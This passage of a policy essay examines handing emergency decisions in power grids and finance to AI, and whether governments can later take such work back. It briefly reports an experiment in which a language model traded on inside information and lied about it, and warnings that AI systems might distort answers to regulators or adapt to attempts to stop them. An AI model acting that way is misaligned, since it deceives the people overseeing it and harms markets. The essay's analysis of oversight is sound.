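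The division is weakest for decisions that take minutes. Spanish operators had about half an hour between the first oscillation and the collapse. In recordings Endesa supplied to EPRI, they discussed a shortage of plants in the south that could control voltage. They cited the merit order, the rule that the cheapest plants run first, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they could override it. According to EPRI, Red Eléctrica itself noted that the emergency measures that day were based on cost rather than effectiveness.

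Deciding whether to run an expensive plant to make the grid safer is a smaller version of the choice about reserves. In those thirty minutes, engineers had to make that decision under a market rule that officials had approved for normal days. A minister could not have helped by joining the call, but months earlier she could have allowed operators to ignore price when the voltage becomes unstable and assured them that nobody would blame them for the cost. The need for such a rule was foreseeable because Spain had struggled with high voltage for years.

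AI advice would be most useful in this interval, when an operator has time to read a recommendation but not to repeat the analysis. Ranking the options by cost reinforces the merit order, while ranking them by safety raises everyone's bills without public notice. Either ranking could be right, and elected officials should know which one the operator sees.

### One learned system for both

Fast and slow decisions stay separate only if the relay that disconnects customers is kept apart from the list of whom to disconnect. A single learned system could merge the two by forecasting shortages, buying reserve capacity and choosing whom to cut off, all to minimize total cost.

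Fixed disconnection lists work badly when many customers have solar panels. A neighbourhood that uses 10 MW may produce 12 MW from its roofs on a sunny afternoon, and cutting it off would make a shortage 2 MW worse. The Iberian panel wants disconnection schemes to take account of this, and EPRI reports that several grid operators have already made theirs more adaptive. A system with current data on every neighbourhood could disconnect fewer people.

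An AI system that decides where to cut power would need a way to compare the harm from different outages. Suppose the grid has to shed 600 MW for an hour, and the system can cut off either a business district, where each lost megawatt-hour costs €12,000, or a residential one, where it costs €5,000. Cutting off the businesses would cause €7.2 million in damage and cutting off the homes €3 million, so the system cuts off the homes. If it does the same in ten emergencies, the same residents lose power ten times, at a total cost of €30 million. Alternating between the districts would have cost €51 million. A government might well accept the extra €21 million for the sake of fairness, but it would first have to know that the software had made the choice.

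Officials can now consult a written list of which customers will lose power first in an emergency. If an AI system recalculated that list every few seconds, the order could change each time, and officials would see a pattern only after many emergencies.

Reserve capacity would become harder to supervise as well. A grid operator can pay for more reserve to cover shortages, or accept that it will sometimes have to disconnect customers. Officials now influence the two separately, through budgets and reliability standards. A system that controlled both could save money by buying less reserve and disconnecting customers slightly more often. Bills would fall at once, but the additional disconnections might take years to show up clearly in the statistics.

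A learned system might also act before a shortage appears. Suppose it predicts a collapse, cuts off customers using 200 MW, and no collapse follows. The only evidence that the cut was necessary is the system's own forecast, so the energy minister is in the same position as the border minister with her forty refused travellers. Engineers could rerun the event in a separate simulation, which would be a real check if it did not share the system's data and assumptions.

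Officials could keep most of the benefit of a learned system and still control the policy. They could specify which groups the system must spare, forbid it to cut off any district twice before all the others have been cut off once, and set the reserve level themselves. The system would choose only within those limits. The old relays could stay in place in case it failed, still set to trip at 49 Hz and not connected to it.

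### The four tests applied to grids

Grids meet the speed test more clearly than any earlier case, since 0.8 seconds is too short even for a trained operator with a hand on the switch. But the fastest devices, like the thermostat, mostly maintain a setting that people chose. In missile defence, the machine has to determine within seconds whether an object is a missile.

The older equipment does well on the opacity test. Anyone with a suitable meter can measure frequency and voltage, and investigators reconstructed the Iberian collapse second by second, although they had trouble getting data from several Spanish companies and could barely see what small rooftop panels had done. Learned systems may be harder to examine. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had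 read or done, or why. This is one person's judgement, but New York's inventory should show whether it holds there.

No modern grid could run without automatic control, but grids depend very little on AI so far. If ERCOT switched off its machine-learning forecasts, it could return to older methods and hold more reserve in case those forecasts were wrong. This would cost money, but the power would stay on. Dependence would grow if an AI system took over switching advice and operators got out of practice at working without it, or if a grid sold off the reserve that better forecasts had made unnecessary.

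Running a grid involves many policy choices, but mostly in slow decisions, where officials already have the time and legal power to act. Grid operators and utilities are the most likely to hold a practical veto, because they draw up the disconnection lists and know better than any minister what a change would do. A software supplier could also gain a veto if one product came to handle both forecasts and disconnection. Regulators can watch for that fairly easily by asking each utility whether any system that predicts a shortage also chooses who loses power.

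## Financial markets and bank runs

Governments leave most trading to private firms. Elected officials get involved when falling prices or a bank run threatens the rest of the economy, because somebody then has to decide whom to rescue with public money. Markets already move so fast that officials have little time to decide, and AI could shorten that time further.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

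On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund manager set out to protect its shares against a fall in the American market by using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that quotes the official findings. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

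The fund's program sold more when trading volume rose. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next, and if 60,000 did, it would sell 5,400. The rule looked cautious because high volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised volume without bringing in new buyers, so the fund's program sold faster.

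Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. Many trading firms' systems then paused automatically to protect their owners, leaving so few buyers that some shares briefly traded for a cent.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). The pause was meant to keep falling prices from triggering stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. It came as the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.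 The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2.51.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to make a considered decision. It seems to have worked by interrupting one set of programs long enough for others to place buy orders.

According to FOW's figures, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45. Investors who were selling for longer than a few moments, including the fund, sold about 80,000 in total, while similar buyers bought only 50,000. Without the fund, the remaining sales of 45,000 would have roughly matched purchases. The fund made less than half of the sales, but that was enough to tip a market already under strain.

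The crash lasted minutes. Two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated it together and released their final findings almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank runs work in a similar way. A bank lends or invests most of its deposits for years, but many customers can withdraw their money whenever they like. If too many do so at once, the bank has to sell investments at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a reason to withdraw too. A customer who thinks the bank is basically sound may still be wise to withdraw before others do.

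Silicon Valley Bank in California served technology companies. On Thursday 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and its managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Together, these sums were about two-thirds of the $211 billion in assets the bank reported in 2021. The state regulator closed the bank that Friday. According to PBS, the run took hours, while those of 2008 took days, and an official review attributed the speed to social media. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's report quoted by beSpacific.

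People started this run and moved the money themselves. The underlying problem was that the bank was badly managed and its supervisors had missed how vulnerable it was, not the speed of the run.

The weekend gave the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer time to respond. On Sunday evening they announced that every depositor would get all their money back, including amounts above the insurance limit. If payment systems operate all night and companies let AI agents manage their cash, the next bank run may continue through the weekend.

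### Why AI could make crises faster

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada use a mathematical model to argue that AI makes an existing weakness worse. In their model, each investor chooses either to run, by selling or withdrawing, or to stay. Staying has a cost and pays off only if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds what the system can withstand.

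AI changes an investor's choice of whether to stay or withdraw in three ways. It gives investors a more accurate picture of how strong the financial system is, so fewer of them leave sound banks by mistake, but nearly all of them leave a weak bank together. It also makes investors more alike, because their AI systems have similar designs and learn from the same vendors' data. And it lets them withdraw faster than people can without it.

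The model has a formula for the effect of speed:

danger level = (cost of staying ÷ reward for staying) × [(human share × humans' chance of getting out in time) + AI share]

A run succeeds whenever the system's strength, the share of investors whose exit it could survive, is below the danger level. Suppose that staying costs half of what it pays when all goes well, and that human investors who try to run have a 60% chance of getting out in time. With only human investors, the danger level is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If AI systems make half the decisions and, as the formula assumes, always get out in time, it rises to 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.40. A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive a run in the first market but collapse in the second, even with the same finances.

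The formula reflects the sensible idea that running is more attractive to investors who are sure they can get their money out in time. The model is still theoretical, and real investors differ in ways it leaves out. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm markets on ordinary days by absorbing small shocks, but to make rare crises worse. A crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

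They also expect AI to be least reliable when decisions matter most. AI learns from past data, but each crisis unfolds differently, and old records can't show how next year's ministers will react. This is a good reason to distrust AI in a crisis, whether it belongs to a bank or to the central bank.

### AI for the authorities, and direct links to firms

Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless want central banks and regulators to acquire AI of their own. They would start by giving the job to the staff responsible for financial stability, where many central banks first gave it to their data or technology departments. Firms would have to list the AI they use for critical functions in an official register. The authorities would then connect their own AI directly to the firms' systems, which would let them try out a rescue before committing to it. Such a trial might go like this:

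1. Officials draft a measure, such as lending £20 billion to banks for a week.
2. The central bank's AI sends the draft to the AI systems of the large banks and funds, with the question of how each would respond.
3. It adds up the answers and finds, say, that the firms would still sell £8 billion of bonds.
4. It sends that total back to the firms, because each may want to sell more once it knows what the others plan.
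5. It repeats the exchange until the answers stop changing, and shows officials the result.

The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, called the system-wide exploratory scenario, in two rounds. The AI version could run many more rounds and finish much sooner.

Firms would have a reason to distort their answers. A bank that wants a cheap loan could exaggerate how many bonds it would sell without one, and its AI might do this without being told to. In an experiment described by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), researchers told a language model to obey securities law, but it traded illegally on inside information and lied about it when that was profitable. The experiment is weak evidence of how often a real trading system would lie. But officials could check a firm's answers only against what it did afterwards, when they would already have lent the money.

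Financial authorities may have to rely on private companies for these systems, as the Pentagon does with Claude. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the authorities will build their own AI, because that would take a large public investment, and expect them to form partnerships with private companies. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* even recommends outsourcing critical AI functions to outside vendors. A central bank that bought its AI from the same vendor as the banks it supervises might make the same mistakes as they do.

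Federated learning could reduce the need for banks to hand over confidential records. Each bank trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the authority only the adjustments to the model, which the authority combines. Supervisors could then use a model trained on every bank's customer data without seeing any customer's account, but they would have less access to the raw records they might need if the combined model looked wrong.

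### A lending facility that opens by itself

Central banks have long lent to firms that run short of cash in a panic, and they prefer to decide each time whether to lend. Danielsson and Uthemann think case-by-case decisions could be too slow, and propose facilities that lend automatically under conditions fixed in advance.

Suppose a central bank promises to lend if the price of a certain government bond falls by 4% within an hour, from £100 to £96. Any eligible bank or fund can then borrow £92 for a week against each bond it hands over as security. Total lending is limited to £46 billion, enough to lend against 500 million bonds.

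If every borrower repays, the public earns some interest. If borrowers with a quarter of the loans fail and the bond has dropped to £85 by then, the central bank is owed £11.5 billion and sells 125 million bonds for about £10.6 billion. It loses roughly £875 million. If all the borrowers failed, it would lose £3.5 billion. Taxpayers bear these losses if the finance ministry has promised to cover them.

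At best, the promise would make borrowing unnecessary. An AI system that accounts for the promise has less to gain from joining a rush to sell, because a strategy that pays only if the price collapses will probably fail. Deposit insurance similarly removes the reason to run. Even with the promise, a trader can still profit from a fall of 3.9%, and a fund that wants a cheap loan has a reason to push the price from £96.50 down to £96.

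The larger problem is that a bond's price doesn't show why it fell. Healthy funds may be selling because they need cash, and a loan solves that problem. Or the government may have announced a budget that makes its debt less attractive, in which case the lower price is probably right. Both happened in Britain in September 2022, when unfunded tax cuts drove bond prices down and forced sales by pension funds made the fall worse. The Bank of England bought bonds for just over two weeks and refused to extend the deadline. It had to judge how much help would stop the forced sales without shielding the government from the effects of its budget.

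| Choices the minister can make in advance | Choices that disappear on the day |
|---|---|
| How large a fall opens the facility | Whether this fall is a panic or a reasonable response to news |
| Which kinds of firm can borrow | Whether a particular firm ought to survive |
| The security, the interest rate and the total limit | Whether to demand something in return, such as a ban on bonuses |
| Who covers the losses | Whether to wait until the next morning |

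A shorter loan would restore some of these choices. If the facility lent only overnight, the minister and the central bank could decide the next morning which loans to renew and on what conditions. They would probably renew most of them, because a refusal could restart the panic, but they would have had a night to find out why prices fell.

### What the authorities have said about AI agents

Few firms have given AI agents much freedom so far. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

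Even so, the Bank of England has become more worried. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and leave markets short of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

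The Bank's view of regulation also changed. For years it maintained that existing rules were enough. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, signalled that AI agents might need their own rules, which Seers (2026) describes as a potential shift. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that keeping a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic".

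The most common concern is that similar agents will respond to the same news in the same way. The Bank is studying this in Project Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Together they want to find out which features of an agent's design make it follow the herd. Designs are easy to compare in a simulation, but real agents will have owners who change their instructions during a sell-off.

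International guidance mostly addresses individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the large economies, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Firms that follow them should catch a badly built agent. But the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that deposits and investments could move dangerously fast even when every agent is doing what its owner intended. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that companies and public authorities rely heavily on a small group of outside providers, a risk that no single firm can fix.

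Breeden also wants central banks to use AI for supervision. She suggests it could combine many kinds of data, perhaps in a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation that would show officials how firms affect one another. Another of her ideas is to write public policy goals into the trading agents' objectives. Somebody would then have to decide how much profit an agent should give up to keep the market stable. If a regulator agreed on that amount with a few software companies, it would be making economic policy that few members of parliament would think to examine.

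### Independent central banks

Central banks already make large decisions in place of politicians, but Valenzuela did not count them as reserved domains because elected officials had agreed to this. In Britain, for example, Parliament gave the Bank of England its powers in a 1998 act and has amended that act since. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out the Financial Policy Committee's duty to find and reduce risks to the financial system as a whole and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy.

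The Bank also has to explain itself on dates known in advance. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025) gave the dates of the committee's next meeting and of the record's publication. When another committee raised interest rates to 4% in November 2026, the Bank published a summary and minutes with the decision (*Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). At a Treasury Select Committee hearing, MPs asked the governor, Andrew Bailey, and three colleagues 75 questions about the stability report (Treasury Select Committee transcript, 2026).

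An AI system that ran emergency lending would need an equivalent for each part of this arrangement.

| Independent central bank | AI-run function |
|---|---|
| A statute | A law that says which decisions the system may make, and within what limits |
| A mandate | A written objective, with tests of whether the system really pursues it |
| Named officials | A person who can suspend the system and has to answer for what it does |
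| Published reasons | A record of the data and the options, which outsiders can check without using the system |
| Repeal by parliament | Staff who have recently done the job without the system |

Giving reasons for decisions may be the part of central bankers' work that is hardest for AI systems to match. A language model can write a fluent explanation of a loan, but the explanation may not describe what led to it. Central bankers can also rationalise, but when committee members disagree, outsiders can read competing accounts of the same evidence in the minutes.

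Ministers choose who sits on the Bank's committees, and members serve fixed terms. But a software update can replace an AI decision-maker overnight, and the new version may be much more willing to lend. To match the central bank's appointment process, the government would have to treat a major update as a new appointment, with a hearing before it took effect.

If a minister overrules a central bank, investors might sell the country's currency, and this can deter a minister as effectively as the fear of queues at the border. But the Bank would keep working if parliament took back control of interest rates, because the same economists would carry out the chancellor's decision. If an AI system were overruled, its work could continue only if the central bank had kept people who could take it over. Independence by statute also leaves open other legal questions about delegation, such as which decisions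 a government may hand over at all.

### The case for circuit breakers

Danielsson and Uthemann mostly propose ways to speed up the authorities. Another approach is to slow down the market with circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading when prices move too far, too fast. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered exchanges to halt trading in any covered share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The United States also has circuit breakers for the whole stock market, which stopped trading for 15 minutes on four occasions in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

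A circuit breaker is easy to supervise because anyone can check the public price against the published threshold to see whether it worked. It also leaves the political decision open, since a halt commits no public money and gives people time to find out what has happened. An automatically triggered loan commits public money before anyone has that information. A fifteen-minute halt gives a minister little time, but enough to learn whether a program has gone wrong or a war has started.

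Trading halts prevent investors who need cash from selling, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it twice closed the market for the day and apparently added to the panic. An advisory committee to the American regulators thought the five-second pause of 2010 had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

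Danielsson and Uthemann accept that circuit breakers have contained high-frequency trading, but they doubt that fixed rules will contain AI systems that can foresee a halt and move their selling to another market. Their objection is serious for a breaker that covers one exchange, but weaker if the halt covers shares, futures and funds together.

Switching off the AI would be harder than halting trading. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that firms may depend on their AI to function, that shutting it down might cause more disruption, and that the systems might adapt to attempts to stop them. Breeden has raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. A trading halt would not require anyone to identify the faulty model first.

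A pause for bank withdrawals would hurt more people. If Silicon Valley Bank could have limited withdrawals to $10 billion a day, it would have needed two weeks to pay out the $140 billion that its customers took or were expected to take. Regulators could have used that time, but some of those customers had to pay wages on the Friday. Governments have accepted such harm before. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week, and Congress passed an emergency banking law in the first days. Elected officials made these decisions because the closure gave them time to do so.

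### The four tests for finance

Trading clearly meets the speed test, and bank runs are getting closer to meeting it. But a government can slow a market down by law, which it cannot do to an incoming missile or a falling grid frequency. Whether emergency lending must become automatic therefore depends partly on how long the public would tolerate a halt. Interest rate decisions don't meet the test, because a committee has weeks to make them.

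In finance, prices are less opaque than the motives behind them. Regulators reconstructed the flash crash from trading records, although it took them months. During a panic, officials often cannot tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and they may have no independent way to check if their AI learned from the same data as the bank's. A rescue is also as hard to judge afterwards as the border system's forty refusals, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

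As of late 2026, modern markets cannot run without automated trading, but they could manage without AI agents. They could quickly come to depend on these agents, because firms that keep people in charge of trades may lose money to firms that don't. The authorities would reach a danger point if private AI systems acted so fast that officials no longer dared to switch off their own.

Unlike most trades, emergency lending involves many decisions that a minister would want to make, because it determines whose losses the public will bear. The triggered facility automates those decisions when the stakes are highest.

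The central bank would most likely hold any veto, because it would design the trigger and understand it better than the finance ministry. Parliament can at least question the central bank and change its powers. A vendor that supplied both the central bank and the firms would be harder to control. Ministers could protect themselves with a timed exercise like the one for nuclear warning, in which a faulty price appears to open the facility and someone with the authority has to close it.

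## Whether people can take delegated work back

A government that delegates a task to an AI system usually keeps the legal right to take it back. Whether it can use that right depends on how much harm the interruption would do and whether anyone still knows how to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

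### When an official would switch a system off

A simple rule shows how dependence becomes a practical veto. An official who wants to keep expected losses low switches a system off only if

chance of harm × size of harm > cost of interruption

Suppose engineers suspect a fault in a system that runs a national service, and an official has the legal power to switch it off. The engineers give the fault a 5% chance of causing a £10 billion loss before they can fix it, so the expected loss is £500 million. The official leaves the system running if switching it off would cost £2 billion, but with the same fault and the same powers, she switches it off if a fallback reduces that cost to £200 million.

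She would act once the chance of harm reached the cost of interruption divided by the size of the harm, which is 20% without the fallback and 2% with it. A fallback therefore also reduces how much she needs to know. If her engineers disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 25%, she can't apply a 20% threshold until somebody settles the argument. With a 2% threshold, she would act on either estimate. This helps most with opaque systems, where nobody can settle such arguments quickly.

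The rule leaves out blame. Voters will probably blame the official for an interruption she ordered, but they may blame the supplier for a failure she allowed. If she counts the second kind of loss at a third of its value, she treats the £500 million as £167 million. That is less than the £200 million the fallback would cost, so she leaves the system running. The rule also leaves out any harm people would cause while working by hand, and any reason to stop other than preventing harm. For example, she may have promised voters a different policy, and keeping that promise would then cost £2 billion.

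Interrupting delegation can also become more disruptive over time without anyone deciding that it should. The people who used to do the work are still on staff in the first year, but most have left ten years later. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models learners who keep adjusting how much they hand over to AI. In the model, delegation improves their results at first but lowers their skill later. Whether they move towards independence or lasting reliance depends on which side of a certain boundary they start. If organisations behave similarly, officials should start practising the fallback while it still seems unnecessary.

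### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how people lose the skills they need to take over from automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then depend on the same operators to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice. A skilled operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while one who has only watched for years may overshoot and make the process oscillate. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

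Operators also lose their mental picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry lacks that picture and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If a minister asks whether her staff could cope without the system, they may therefore truthfully say yes, but that would stop being true when they retire. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely deal with a real problem. A finance ministry would probably treat the same success as a reason to cut the training budget.

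### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. They compared 795 procedures from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

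The centres switched AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept getting practice without it, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused this fall, anyone designing a fallback can't assume that such practice will be enough to preserve the skills the fallback needs.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often men. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suspects that a heavier workload caused the fall, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382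 after AI was introduced.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the fact that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per procedure fell by about a fifth, much like the main detection rate, although that fall could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, which does support the objection.

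A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of procedures before they used AI and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian team, which includes Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggests that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

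That would be reassuring, since a government that switched a system off for good would get its experts' skills back. But the experienced Norwegian doctors detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to become dependent.

The rest of the medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later.

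Experiments outside medicine are less encouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use a chatbot, and then removed it without warning. That group solved 57% of the last three problems, and the others solved 74%. In a second experiment, which corrected a flaw in how the first had excluded participants, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

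Some participants had probably got used to not trying, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't erase what someone knows about fractions. In the first experiment, they also skipped more problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results do not establish lasting skill loss, and cites another experiment that found no later decline.

The effect on beginners may last longer, because they never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. Those with AI were worse afterward at reading and debugging code on their own, which is much of what supervising an AI programmer requires. The trainee endoscopists may have done better because a detector only points at a spot on the screen, and the doctor still has to look at it and decide.

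### Pilots flying by hand

Airlines have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, removing the automation in stages. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Their manual control skills were mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic controls off.

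Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing. None of the pilots had been practising this kind of navigation.

An independent source of information is little use to people who are out of the habit of checking it. The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter, left the others working, and disabled the warning. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked another one.

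Two other studies are less reassuring about hand control. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. They believed they were still highly skilled, but performed below the standard for an American airline licence on every manoeuvre. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 pilots and found that long-haul crews, who make few flights a month, did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Casner's team counted only errors that would matter in operation, which may explain why its pilots looked better. On either measure, an official has to test her staff to find out whether they could take over, because she can't rely on their confidence or years of service.

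### What makes a fallback real

The American aviation regulator advises airlines to give pilots more chances to fly manually, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*. Bainbridge suggested that operators in industrial plants take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. A cancer doctor in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) plans at least one treatment a week without AI and calls it "sharpening the blade". *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes other methods, such as making workers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.

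The pilots' results suggest that staff should mainly practise thinking skills, such as working out what is happening, what comes next and which instrument to doubt. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

A fallback also needs data that does not come from the automated system. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the most important readings straight to the operator's display and leave the finer detail to software. The border service could do the equivalent by bringing back the random manual checks, which would give officers some evidence independent of the risk scores.

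The most convincing test is to run the service without the system. Suppose the border's 100,000 daily arrivals are spread evenly over ten terminals, and the service runs one terminal by hand for a day each week, so that each is tested every ten weeks. Handling that terminal's 10,000 travellers takes 50 of the service's 150 officers. The exercise would quickly show whether the officers have usable instructions about whom to stop. It would not prove that the country could run all ten terminals by hand, which would take 500 officers. The service would need another 350 people who normally do other jobs but have recent practice at this one.

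The service should also measure the officers' performance on those days. The Polish centres regularly worked without AI, but they learned that detection had fallen only because someone compared the figures. Outsiders should run the larger exercises, as they would in fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems, because an agency that reports its own failure may lose money or independence.

Suppliers have to be replaceable too. The Pentagon's switch from Claude was due to take about seven months, even with several competitors eager for the work. A government could shorten such a switch by keeping its own test cases and always giving a second supplier a small share of the work. This protects the government if a supplier withdraws or raises its price, but not if both suppliers' models share a weakness.

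People can't be the fallback for the fastest tasks. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Grid operators can follow this advice by keeping their old relays as a backup to any newer AI system. The equivalent for interceptors in orbit is less clear.

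### Lessons from administrative law

A fallback lets officials take work back, but they still have to decide what to delegate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules under which legislatures give power to expert agencies. The paper covers using AI to govern AI, which is narrower than the cases here, but the problem is much the same. A legislature gives power to an agency that knows more than it does and may not share its aims.

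| Caputo's lesson | How American law applies it to agencies | A possible equivalent for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature can empower a body and still restrain it | Courts decide how far to defer to an agency's reading of its own powers | Officials widen or narrow what a system may do alone as they learn more about it |
| Delegate for limited purposes, and keep some subjects back | Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" and be explicit about major questions | People design the rules for autonomous military AI, or closely direct the design |
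| Procedure can make up for a lack of expertise | Courts check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons | The system records its evidence and reasons for reviewers to examine |
| Affected people should take part | Agencies publish draft rules and consider comments | Officials publish proposed settings and answer objections |
| Relying on others' expertise can be sensible | Congress does not try to do the agencies' work itself | Officials don't repeat every calculation |

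Caputo would let AI propose policy and make some decisions itself. In one of his examples, an AI system researches and proposes the threshold at which a company must test a model for dangerous abilities, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. In another, AI decides where to send the people who test models for safety, but a person must approve any very large shift. The border minister could likewise have the system calculate how many innocent people each setting would stop, and then choose the setting herself.

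Requiring true reasons is harder, since a model's explanation of its decision may be false. Caputo is fairly hopeful, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning. He thinks these methods could eventually offer a better guarantee of true reasons than human agencies do. The methods are not yet reliable enough for officials to depend on, but nobody can inspect an agency head's thinking this way.

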